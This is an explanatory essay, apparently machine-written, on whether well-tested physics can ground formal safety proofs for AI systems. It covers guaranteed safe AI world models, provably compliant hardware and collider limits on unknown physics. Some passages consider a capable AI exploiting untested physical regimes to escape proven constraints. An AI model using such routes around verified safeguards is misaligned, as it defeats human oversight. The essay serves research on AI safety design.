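# Whether well-tested fundamental physics can ground safety proofs about macroscopic outcomes

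## The proposal to base safety proofs on physical law

A formal proof of safety is a mathematical argument that a machine or program can never reach a state its designers have ruled out, written in a logical language exact enough for a computer to check every step. Engineers have produced such proofs for small but important pieces of software, including seL4, the core of an operating system. Some AI safety researchers hope to do the same for systems built around advanced AI, because a proof covers all cases, including those never tested.

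A safety proof about a machine, such as a robot or a data centre, holds for a mathematical description of the machine and whatever it acts on. If the description is wrong, the machine may do harm even though the proof is valid. Several advocates of provable safety propose taking the description from fundamental physics. The laws that govern ordinary matter are among the most precisely tested statements in science, and no AI system, however capable, can break them. A description that followed from those laws would be as reliable as they are, and so would a safety proof about it.

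### A robot arm and a forbidden zone

Engineers at Johns Hopkins University built an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool. The robot senses the surgeon's push and lets the tool move, but it resists near a boundary chosen before the operation and should stop the tool at the boundary. Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013) proved in *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* that the tool never crosses the boundary in a one-dimensional version of the problem with a single boundary.

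Let p be the tool's distance from the boundary, with negative values on the forbidden side, and let f be the force of the surgeon's hand, negative when the surgeon pushes toward the boundary. Far from the boundary the tool moves with velocity g·f, where g is a constant. Within a distance D of the boundary, a push toward it has less and less effect:

p′ = g · (p/D) · f

Here p′ is the tool's velocity. The property to prove is

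(p ≥ 0) → [ctrl] (p ≥ 0)

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of the control program", so the line means that if the tool starts on the safe side, it stays there at every moment, whatever the surgeon does. The proof goes case by case. A push away from the boundary only increases p. A push toward it from far off can bring the tool no closer than distance D before the slower rule takes over. Under the slower rule, with a steady force, the equation has the solution p(t) = p(0)·e^(gft/D). Since f is negative, p shrinks but never falls below zero, so the tool approaches the boundary without crossing it. KeYmaera, a theorem-proving program, completes the proof automatically once an engineer supplies one hint, a statement that stays true each time round the control loop.

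*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a quantitative safety guarantee with three parts, and the example has all of them. The equations are the *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The condition p ≥ 0 is the *safety specification*, a precise statement, in the world model's terms, of which outcomes are acceptable. KeYmaera is the *verifier*, the program or procedure that proves or bounds compliance with the specification, relative to the world model.

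That last qualification matters even for a machine this small. The one-dimensional model assumes that the surgeon's force is constant during each step, that the controller runs continuously with no lag, and that the circuit that turns force into motion is perfect. None of these assumptions is quite true of the robot. In a companion paper, *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) added the delay that digital computation introduces, and warned that a model without it is "a poor approximation that may lead to inaccurate conclusions". The robot's designers had already tested it in a procedure on a cadaver, but Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that a control algorithm developed for it was in general unsafe and described exactly what could go wrong. They then designed a replacement and proved it safe for all inputs and any number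 of boundaries. Their model still treats a scaling factor as constant, although in the real robot it depends on the force through exponential terms.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act in the physical world, points out that a program verified against a correct specification can still act unsafely if its model of the current state is wrong or if an action has effects that were not modelled. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a proof of a superintelligence's good behaviour is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the world works. It cites Einstein's 1921 remark that mathematical laws are certain only so far as they do not refer to reality.

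### World models from Level 0 to Level 5

Dalrymple, Skalse and their fifteen co-authors use the name *guaranteed safe AI* for the family of proposals that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give quantitative guarantees. They point out that without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. People mostly care about outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt, and connecting an output to an outcome requires a description of what happens in between.

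In the formal version of their definition, a world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. Using a set lets the model express both ordinary risk, like the odds on a die, and ignorance of the odds themselves, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of an AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) with a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to allow too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

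Dalrymple and colleagues rank the many possible sources of world models by how much safety each would give if somebody managed to build a model from it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the way the AI works. |
| 1 | A trained simulator that is a black box. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have written. |
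| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have audited in full. |
| 4 | Models "formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws". |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model, because nobody has written down the assumptions at Level 0 and a proof at Level 5 would not need any assumptions.

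A single system can combine models at different levels. The authors suggest that engineers might reach Level 5 for a sensor, but they don't expect that much rigour for social phenomena. For people, they recommend the method used in the surgical proof, which shows that the tool stays safe whatever force the surgeon applies. A larger world model could likewise list the behaviours open to each person and require the verifier to prove safety for all of them. Engineers already write adequate models by hand where they know or control the surroundings, as with some aircraft controllers. The authors think that machine learning or some other automatic method may have to produce the model where an AI deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem.

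Level 4 introduces physics, an approach the proposal describes as "very ambitious". A sound abstraction is, roughly, a simplified model that allows everything the detailed model can do, so anything impossible in the simplified model is also impossible in the detailed one. If the detailed model is fundamental physics, a proof about the simplified model holds for anything that obeys physics and fits the description.

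They briefly defend their confidence in physics, conceding that the field is unfinished but saying there is good reason to think that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. They give the example of quantum gravity, the missing theory that would join gravity to quantum mechanics, whose effects appear irrelevant to today's AI systems. In support, they cite the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the laws behind everyday phenomena are already known.

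Under the proposal, the specification must forbid harm and also require that the system never moves beyond the domains where the physical theories are known to be accurate. The guarantee holds only if the verifier proves that the system meets both requirements. For example, if an AI could build a device to reach some exotic physical regime, the verifier would have to prove that the AI could not use it.

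The authors also acknowledge a difficulty, "the immense computational complexity of producing and verifying such models". They hope to reduce it by stacking approximate models, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as made of molecules, molecules as made of atoms, and atoms as made of elementary particles. A footnote adds a limit that no amount of computing would remove. Whether a given molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed, because they can't be deduced from the laws of physics alone. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws among the research directions for safety by design, but also says that they "remain challenging to construct".

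### Provably compliant hardware

Eight months before that framework appeared, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed a more specific plan in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, describe it as one member of the guaranteed safe AI family. Under the plan, powerful AI would run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. The processor, called provably compliant hardware, would check the proof and run only code that passes. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to drones, laboratory equipment and chip factories through "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks an action against a specification before the device performs it.

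One example is a terrorist plot in which a group wants an AI to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it. Under the proposal, the design software would release only designs that came with a proof of safety, and data-centre chips would run only certified programs. DNA synthesizers would not operate without a proof, nor would the drones take off. The plot fails if any one of these safeguards works.

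The proofs would be far too long for people to write or read, so AI would find them. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on the fact that a proof may be very hard to find yet easy to check. They mention a proof checker written in 300 lines of Python. People would have to trust the checker and understand the specification, but they would not have to trust the AI that found the proof.

This plan uses physics both as an analogy and as a foundation. Tegmark and Omohundro write that, from the point of view of software, the guarantees of compliant hardware are "analogous to immutable laws of physics", in that a program could no more run without a valid proof than an inventor could build a perpetual motion machine. But an adversary can heat, cut or irradiate a chip, and its rules hold only while its material behaves as the designers intended, so physics also has to serve as the foundation. In his December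 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that "provable" meant harm "being impossible according to the laws of physics", not a case good enough to persuade a judge.

Tegmark and Omohundro's case for insisting on proof rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may well find one. For a physical device, the axioms would have to describe its physics, and nobody has a general method for writing such axioms.

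Tegmark and Omohundro include building one in their list of challenge problems. They say any physical system can be approximated as a classical or quantum computation, so the task is to bound the error of the approximation and turn that into a practical bound on what the device does. The method would have to work for locks, motors and DNA synthesizers as well as processors. Physicists already have much of the material for this in a hierarchy of approximations, with one set of equations for fluids, for instance, and another for elastic solids. Tegmark and Omohundro write that formalizing the hierarchy in *Modern Classical Physics*, a textbook by Kip Thorne and Roger Blandford, "would be a valuable step". They also propose that the hardware detect tampering and erase its secret keys in response.

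Practical work has begun closer to software. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs. In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that it would focus first on cybersecurity, then extend to energy networks, medical devices and other physical systems as the tools mature.

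### The argument in five premises

Dalrymple and colleagues give the case for Level 4 in a single paragraph. Spelled out, it needs five premises.

1. *Physicists know the laws that govern everyday matter, and those laws are accurate.* For the surgical robot, this covers the metal of the arm, the current in its motors and the light that its position sensors pick up.
2. *Everything in scope depends on those laws alone.* If anything outside the physicists' list could push the tool, a proof that considered only the listed forces would miss it.
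3. *Somebody can prove that a usable model is a sound abstraction of those laws.* The rule p′ = g·(p/D)·f would have to follow, within stated margins of error, from the physics of the arm, its motors and its electronics.
4. *The real device and its surroundings match the description in the model.* The arm in the operating theatre must have the parts, the wiring and the starting position that the proof takes for granted.
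5. *The model's vocabulary can define the outcome to be avoided.* For the robot the definition is p < 0. The surgeon's actual concern is injury to the patient, and the boundary stands in for it.

The premises fit together as a chain of sets, where each set contains possible histories of the system and each lies inside the next:

what the real system does ⊆ what physics allows the described system to do ⊆ what the model allows ⊆ what the specification permits

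Premises 1, 2 and 4 support the link on the left, and premise 3 supports the one in the middle. The verifier proves the link on the right. This is the only step that is ordinary formal verification, of the kind done with KeYmaera for the robot. Premise 5 ensures that the specification permits only what people can accept.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex or chaotic to model well enough. They reply, in part, that a world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps within it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of one in ten thousand and a thousand steps, that is about 90 per cent. They also note that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans very reliably. They reason that if an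 AI can predict the world that well, sufficiently accurate models of it must be possible.

Their broadest reply is that any method of making an AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that may be false. A developer who relies on testing, for example, assumes that the test situations resemble those the system will meet in use. Writing such assumptions down in a world model lets a regulator or critic challenge them. It also lets a runtime monitor, a component that compares the running system with the model, trigger a fallback when the two differ. They conclude that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to show that a system meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure by any other means that the system meets it.

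## How much of everyday physics is settled

Premises 1 and 2 hold that physicists know the laws of everyday matter and that nothing outside those laws affects it. Advocates of provable safety base both premises on Carroll's *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), which argues that, at the level of particles and fields, physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life.

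He calls these laws the *Core Theory*, meaning the Standard Model of particle physics together with general relativity for weak gravity. The Standard Model covers the known elementary particles and every known force except gravity. The name comes from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who wrote in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that it is "perverse" to leave gravity out of an inventory of what physicists have established.

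Carroll's claim applies to the *everyday-life regime*, the range of energies, densities and gravitational fields that people and their machines normally meet. It takes in sunlight and the nuclear reactions that produce it, but leaves out the early universe and the surroundings of black holes and neutron stars. The argument has six steps:

1. There are good reasons to believe that the laws underlying everyday life take the form of an effective quantum field theory.
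2. The Core Theory is a theory of this form, and it agrees with all experimental data so far within the everyday-life regime.
3. Such a theory could need changing in only two ways. The known fields might behave differently from what physicists think, or there might be additional fields.
4. A change in the known fields big enough to matter would grossly violate what physicists expect of effective field theories, and experiments limit such changes too.
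5. Experiments also imply that any additional fields are too heavy, too rare or too weakly coupled to ordinary matter to make a difference.
6. So there is good reason to believe that physicists completely know these laws.

### Effective field theories and their cutoffs

A quantum field theory treats particles as excitations of fields that fill all of space. An *effective field theory* is a quantum field theory that is accurate below a stated energy, whatever the physics above that energy is. Such theories are possible because, in quantum mechanics, resolving finer detail takes more energy. A low-energy process cannot resolve the smallest structures in nature, so physicists can describe the process without knowing what those structures are.

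In practice, the physicist picks a cutoff energy, Λ, higher than any energy in the process under study, and leaves out all contributions from above it. Their influence survives only in the coefficients of the low-energy equations. For a single field φ, the potential energy becomes an infinite series:

V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here m is the field's mass and the c's are plain numbers, which physicists expect to be neither very large nor very small. Each term from the fifth power on has Λ in its denominator. In a process of energy E, these terms are suppressed by factors of E/Λ, (E/Λ)² and so on, so they hardly matter far below the cutoff. The Core Theory already includes every unsuppressed term that its symmetries allow.

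Carroll sets the cutoff of the Core Theory, Λ, at 10¹¹ electronvolts (eV), an energy that physicists have explored thoroughly at the Large Hadron Collider. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt. Chemical reactions involve a few eV per particle, and a proton in a speeding bullet has about 0.01 eV of kinetic energy. The fusion of deuterium and tritium releases 1.8 × 10⁷ eV. Carroll leaves some margin by putting the top of the everyday-life regime at 10⁹ eV. For a process at that energy E, one factor of E/Λ is a hundredth, and for a chemical process at 10 eV it is one ten-billionth.

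Newton's theory of gravity came with no such limit. Astronomers could check the inverse-square law against the planets, but nothing in the law indicated where it would fail. It might have failed for very strong gravity, very weak gravity, high speeds or antimatter. Only experience showed that it fails for strong gravity, where general relativity is needed. With an effective field theory, physicists know in advance that the theory may fail at high energies, and they can trust it below the cutoff even in situations that nobody has tested. For a safety proof, this is the most valuable part of the argument, since an adversary may well create such situations.

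That trust depends on assumptions. The physicist Steven Weinberg argued that any theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it satisfies four conditions:

- It obeys quantum mechanics.
- It obeys Lorentz invariance, the principle that the laws are the same for all observers in steady motion.
- It is local, in the sense that experiments far apart do not affect each other's results.
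- It describes particle-like excitations at low energies.

Weinberg called this result a "folk theorem", since nobody has proved it rigorously, and the explicit arguments for it work only where fields are weak. Carroll grants that any of the assumptions could be false or only approximate, although experimenters have tested them to impressive accuracy. He offers "good reasons" and says an airtight proof is essentially impossible. A safety proof built on the Core Theory would therefore have to take the theory as an axiom.

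### How colliders limit what is missing

Suppose an unknown particle X could push on the electrons in a machine. It would need a way to interact with them, say by exchanging another unknown particle, Y. In quantum field theory, a rule called crossing symmetry ties the strength of that process to the strength of another, in which an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, annihilate into a Y that decays into an X and an anti-X. Physicists can therefore, in principle, use collisions of ordinary matter to make anything that can disturb it.

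Physicists have looked for unknown particles by measuring how fast Z bosons decay. Z bosons are heavy particles that decay almost at once, and the Large Electron–Positron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, produced large numbers of them. The more kinds of particle a Z can decay into, the faster it decays, so its decay rate gives a count of the light, invisible kinds. The count was 2.9840 ± 0.0082, close to the three kinds physicists know of, the neutrinos. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one hits an atom.

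Particles too heavy for today's colliders to produce could still exist, but if they were drifting through the Solar System, they could not together outweigh the dark matter there without astronomers noticing the extra mass. For particles of 10¹¹ eV, the limit is about three per litre of space.

Colliders might also miss a very light particle whose effects add up to a force between large objects, as gravity's do. Experimenters test for this by measuring the forces between objects of different chemical composition. At distances above a tenth of a millimetre, they have ruled out any new force as strong as gravity. At a thousandth of a millimetre, a new force could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but that is only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism. At the scale of atoms the limit is looser, about a millionth of the strength of electromagnetism.

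These limits are useful to a verifier even if the Core Theory is incomplete. A world model could include an unknown force of any size the experiments allow, and the verifier could then check that the machine stays safe whatever the size of that force.

### The electron and the muon

Electrons behave like tiny magnets, and a number called g relates the magnet's strength to the electron's spin. Early quantum theory predicted that g was exactly 2. Its true value is slightly larger because the electron interacts with short-lived fluctuations of every field that can affect it. An unknown field would also shift the value, so physicists compare the measured excess, (g − 2)/2, with the prediction.

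A team now at Northwestern University measured the excess with a single electron in an electromagnetic trap. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025), a review, gives the result as (1,159,652,180.59 ± 0.13) × 10⁻¹². The measurement determines g itself to 0.13 parts per trillion, according to *100 years of spin* (2026).

The prediction is less certain because it requires a measured value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. The two best measurements, one with caesium atoms and one with rubidium, disagree by about 5.5 standard deviations. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) reports that the measured excess is 2.3 standard deviations below the prediction with the caesium value and 1.7 above it with the rubidium value. *100 years of spin* finds that, with a value midway between the two, theory and experiment agree to within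 0.7 parts per trillion. Physicists have yet to resolve the disagreement between the two measurements, which falls within the everyday-life regime, but at about one part in a billion it is far too small to matter to a motor or a chip.

The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, is in most theories about 43,000 times more sensitive to heavy unknown particles. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, set the measured excess beside the theorists' 2025 prediction:

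| | Muon excess, (g − 2)/2 | Relative uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.001 165 920 715 | 124 parts per billion |
| Predicted | 0.001 165 920 33 | 530 parts per billion |

The measured and predicted values of the muon's magnetic moment differ by less than the uncertainty in the prediction. For about two decades they had seemed to disagree, at one point by about 3.5 standard deviations, and many physicists hoped that an unknown particle was responsible. The discrepancy disappeared when theorists changed how they compute the contribution of quarks and gluons, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. They used to infer it from data on electron–positron collisions, but for the 2025 prediction they calculated it directly from the equations of the strong force. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) reports that the new calculations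 seem to settle the puzzle but conflict with other experimental results. Aguillard and colleagues say that physicists must resolve this conflict before they can make a firm comparison with theory. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, estimate that the prediction must become four times more precise to make full use of the measurement.

Physicists have found other possible discrepancies with the Standard Model at higher energies. LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, examined about 650 billion decays of B mesons, which are short-lived particles containing a heavy quark. The results for one type of decay, which happens about once in a million times, still do not match the prediction, according to Space Daily's *At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, physicists examined a dataset* (2026). The mismatch is below the five standard deviations that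 physicists require for a discovery, and effects of the strong force make the prediction hard to calculate precisely. In *'Very, very exciting!'*, Torbet (2026) asks whether it is time to abandon the Standard Model. In *LHCb finds evidence for a one-in-10-billion B-meson decay*, Feldman (2026) reports that LHCb has also found evidence of a decay that happens about once in ten billion times, which further constrains new physics.

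Even if the mismatch is real, premise 1 probably still holds. Making a B meson takes about 5 × 10⁹ eV, it decays in around a trillionth of a second, and ordinary matter contains none. An unknown particle that showed up only in such decays would be one of the heavy or weakly coupled kinds that Carroll expects physicists to find.

### Habryka's bet

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a sceptical essay on formal verification for AI safety, arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that physics does have one, and cited Carroll. Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, then offered to bet at high odds that Carroll is wrong. He expected at least one common everyday experience to depend on physics nobody yet understands, such as how gravity and quantum theory fit together. He admitted the bet would be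 hard to settle, and said he would concede if a reasonably broad consensus of physicists disagreed with him.

Omohundro argued that any failure of the Core Theory in ordinary conditions would be the biggest news in physics for fifty years. He recalled that measurements of the proton's size that differed by about 4 per cent led to hundreds of papers before physicists seemed to resolve the matter. Habryka doubted that anyone would notice a failure, because nobody can compute what the Standard Model predicts for turbulence, most materials or common manufacturing processes, and so check whether they obey it. He added that scientists often spot the flaws in a theory only once they have a better one. For example, the errors in Newton's account of the planets could pass for noise until relativity revealed a pattern in them.

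The general point is a good one, although the example is not ideal, because astronomers had found the anomaly in Mercury's orbit more than fifty years before Einstein explained it. A reader of Carroll's earlier blog post, *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge*, made the same point by imagining a world where nobody had discovered quantum mechanics. Physicists there could study photosynthesis without suspecting that anything was missing, and would blame its complexity for their failure to explain it. The muon's history also supports Habryka, because even for a single particle, physicists spent some twenty years unable to tell whether the theory had failed or they had misjudged what it predicts.

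Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, agreed with Omohundro. He argued that one can't simply suppose a new effect that appears only in large collections of atoms, because almost any such effect that a physicist could write down would also disturb single atoms or particles, where tests are extremely strict. Experiments show, for instance, that the charges of the electron and the proton cancel to within one part in 10²¹. Byrnes also thought that physicists generally know what their simplifications leave out and why it is safe to leave it out. Habryka disagreed. He thought that the simplifications are specific to each application, and that engineers often cope with what they can't model by overbuilding.

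The disagreement about the laws depends on locality. If the laws are local, the force from an object is the sum of the forces from its particles, so physicists who understand the particles won't find a new force in the aggregate. Carroll lists a failure of locality first among the loopholes in his own argument, before the possibilities that quantum measurements may not be purely random and that the world may not be entirely physical. A non-local force might depend on how particles are arranged, so a human brain could produce it even if a cantaloupe made of the same particles did not. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully, and he sees little reason to. A safety engineer has slightly more reason to care than a physicist does, because a powerful AI could build arrangements of matter that have never existed. Still, the evidence for locality is very good and Habryka named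 no everyday phenomenon that appears to break the known laws, so Byrnes and Omohundro have the better case on the narrow question of the laws.

Habryka gave two examples of gaps in the theory's coverage, cosmic rays and dark matter. Cosmic rays are particles from space, and the most energetic on record had about 3 × 10²⁰ eV. The cutoff applies to the collision energy in the centre-of-mass frame, which is much lower. For a proton of energy E that hits a proton at rest, it is about √(2E · 9.4 × 10⁸ eV). That comes to 8 × 10¹⁴ eV for the record particle, about sixty times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Collisions outside the tested domain therefore do occur in nature, a few kilometres above the ground.

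Omohundro replied that such particles are rare and that an adversary would find them extremely difficult to make. The collisions also happen high in the atmosphere, and the particles that reach the ground are mostly muons and other familiar types, at energies where the Core Theory is well tested. These particles can flip a bit in a memory chip by knocking electrons loose in the silicon. A verifier needs a limit on how often that happens, which engineers can measure, but not a theory of the original collision.

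Dark matter is a gap in the Standard Model, but there is very little of it nearby. At the density Carroll uses, the volume of the Earth contains about half a kilogram, which passes through ordinary matter with no effect that anyone has detected. Another reader of *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* found a subtler way for unknown physics to affect daily life. A physicist who discovers a new particle might drink a beer to celebrate, so the particle would have helped cause an everyday event. Its influence still passes through detectors, screens and nerves, all of which obey the Core Theory. In a safety proof, such a signal is an outside input, and the model has to allow for any input that could arrive.

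### Revisions of physics and the tested domain

Long before the current proposals, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) that the best understanding of physical law "seems to radically change from time to time". A proof that an AI is safe under current physics might therefore lose its relevance when physics is next revised.

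Past revisions of fundamental physics have mostly left the old theories in place as good approximations. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics a century after Einstein. Carroll's argument gives a reason to expect the same of the Core Theory, because whatever replaces it at high energies will have to reproduce it at low ones, provided the assumptions behind effective field theory hold. Newton's equations are slightly wrong even for bridges, so a proof with no margin for error could fail after such a revision, while a stated tolerance could let it survive.

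A revision can also reveal that something outside the old domain is possible. A chemist in 1890 could have argued from well-tested laws that a few kilograms of metal could not destroy a city. The argument would have held for chemical reactions but not for nuclear fission. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add the condition that the system must stay inside the tested domain.

To meet their condition, the verifier would use the Core Theory to prove that the system stays where the theory applies. This is not circular if the system starts inside that domain, because the theory is accurate until the system leaves. It therefore correctly describes every way the system could leave, and a proof that the system can't leave in any of these ways is sound. The proof about the surgical robot has the same structure. Particles that arrive from outside, like cosmic rays, need separate treatment.

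Creating conditions where current theory fails is also hard. The Large Hadron Collider uses a 27-kilometre ring of magnets. Omohundro suggests using current theory to calculate the least time and energy an AI would need to create such conditions. Carroll observes that the last discovery in fundamental physics to find a use in technology was arguably the pion, in 1947. He argues that the remaining undiscovered particles either need enormous accelerators to produce and vanish almost instantly, or interact too weakly to be useful. If he is right, even an AI that discovered new physics would struggle to exploit it.

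Ammann makes a more cautious assumption, excluding AI that can discover and exploit new physical principles. This protects premise 1, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the most capable systems, which are the ones that worry many people most. Someone also has to judge whether a particular AI has this ability, and that judgment can't be derived from physics.

### Supervenience and derivability

*Supervenience*, the philosophical term Carroll uses in his title, means that nothing can differ at the large scale unless something differs at the small scale. If everyday life supervenes on the Core Theory, two operating theatres with exactly the same arrangement of particles and fields can't differ in any other way, such as in whether the patient is injured.

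Some philosophers doubt that small-scale facts always determine large-scale ones. Adlam (2024) argues in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* that the renormalization group, the procedure physicists use to rewrite a theory as they move from one scale to another, is reversible except at certain special points. If so, the mathematics would treat large and small scales almost symmetrically and would not require the small to be more basic. Large-scale constraints might shape small-scale behaviour instead.

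If that were true, a model built up from the smallest parts could leave something out. But Adlam does not present the argument as conclusive, and it relies on the structure of quantum field theory and conceptual problems within it, not on any experiment that the theory failed to predict. The argument is a weak reason to doubt what the Core Theory implies for a robot or a chip.

A greater difficulty for safety proofs is that supervenience, the claim that small-scale facts fix large-scale ones, does not provide a derivation. Adlam separates it from the claim that scientists should study the large by deriving it from the small. Even if small-scale facts completely fix large-scale ones, a derivation could require assumptions too complex for any human scientist to formulate. Wilczek lists several reasons why known laws may not yield predictions, including extreme sensitivity to starting conditions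 and the impossibility of measuring a complete quantum state. Carroll claims only supervenience. He says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that physicists understand the higher levels, and he adds that knowing about atoms and particles does little to explain psychology or economics.

Premise 3 requires a derivation, with stated margins of error, for a particular machine. Habryka and Byrnes disagreed less about this than their argument about the laws suggests. Habryka expected formal verification to fail because of the gaps between levels of description. Byrnes had claimed only that a computer with unlimited power, given nothing but the Core Theory, would correctly predict facts such as the freezing point of water. He said he probably agreed with Habryka about formal verification.

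## Why large systems cannot be computed from the microscopic laws

Byrnes imagined a computer with unlimited power that predicts the freezing point of water from the Core Theory alone. Real computers face four separate obstacles. A complete description of a large quantum system takes too much memory. In many systems, small errors grow until a forecast is useless. Nobody can measure the starting state of a hospital or a city in the detail a simulation would need. For some idealized systems, no algorithm can answer every question about their distant future, even with perfect data and unlimited time.

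### The size of a quantum state

Recording whether each of n coins shows heads or tails takes n bits. Describing n quantum particles, each with two possible states, takes far more, because the particles can be in a combination of all their joint arrangements at once. The full quantum state assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each of the 2ⁿ arrangements. Ten particles need 1,024 amplitudes, and 300 need about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a memory that stored one amplitude on each atom would be too small by a factor of about twenty billion.

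This number measures the memory needed to store a complete list. It does not prove that every question about 300 particles is hard. Many of the states that occur in practice have much shorter descriptions, and physicists can often calculate a single quantity, such as an energy, without writing out the state.

To calculate the properties of nuclei from quarks, physicists use a shortcut called lattice quantum chromodynamics. They replace space and time with a grid of points and estimate averages from random samples of the fields on the grid. In *Quark-Mass Dependence of Light-Nuclei Masses from Lattice QCD*, Chakraborty, Chavez and colleagues (2026) used a grid with 64 points along each of its four dimensions, enough for a box about five millionths of a nanometre wide. The largest nucleus they attempted was helium-4, which has two protons and two neutrons. They obtained energies for it only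 by giving the quarks larger masses than they have in nature. At the real masses, noise swamped the signal for both helium-3 and helium-4. They had a usable result only for deuterium, which has one proton and one neutron, and could say only that it was consistent with a weakly bound nucleus.

The noise grows exponentially as protons and neutrons are added, so the shortcut needs less memory but too many samples. *Resolving the structure of bound states using lattice quantum field theories* (2026) describes the use of these methods to understand the internal dynamics of light nuclei as "still in its infancy". A silicon nucleus usually has 28 protons and neutrons, and a gram of silicon contains about 2 × 10²² nuclei. Chip designers can use measured properties of the nucleus, but a proof about the chip then depends on those measurements as well as on the Core Theory.

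Living things are even harder to simulate. In the essay that started the argument between Habryka and Omohundro, Dickson pointed to a 2022 simulation of a "minimal cell", a bacterium with a pared-down set of genes and about two billion atoms. The simulation covered 20 minutes of the cell's life and tracked chemical reactions, not the quantum states of the atoms. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, and a new virus might take years to cause harm. Dickson concluded that nobody will soon prove a virus harmless by simulating it in a human body.

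### How fast errors grow

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially. An initial error δ₀ grows as

δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(λt)

where λ is the growth rate. The error multiplies by e, about 2.7, in each period of length 1/λ, which physicists call the e-folding time. Suppose an observer measures the starting state to one part in 10¹⁰, and the forecast becomes worthless once the error is as large as the system's whole range. That happens when e^(λt) reaches 10¹⁰, after about 23 e-folding times. If the observer makes the measurement a million times more precise, the forecast lasts for about 37 e-folding times, a gain of only 14.

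Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, uses digits to explain why chaotic systems are hard to predict. A typical chaotic system repeatedly stretches and folds its space of possible states. Each step in effect moves the digits of the starting position one place to the left, so a digit too small to matter at first eventually becomes the leading one. Predicting t steps ahead therefore requires roughly t digits of the starting position.

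*What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (2019) estimated that limit using two global models, with grids of 9 and 3 kilometres. It found that skilful forecasts now reach about 10 days ahead, and that cutting the error in the starting data tenfold would extend that by up to 5 days. This implies that errors grow by a factor of e about every two days. Kerry Emanuel, a co-author, put the ultimate limit at around two weeks in a Penn State announcement.

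The atmosphere is less predictable than the formula above implies, so there is a limit to how far ahead it can be forecast, however precise the measurements. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest eddies spread to eddies twice as large, then twice as large again, and that smaller eddies pass on their errors faster. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide turns over in about 63 per cent of the time. Taking the longest delay as 1, the delays add up as 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …, which never exceeds about 2.7 however many terms there are. Measuring ever smaller eddies therefore extends the forecast by less and less.

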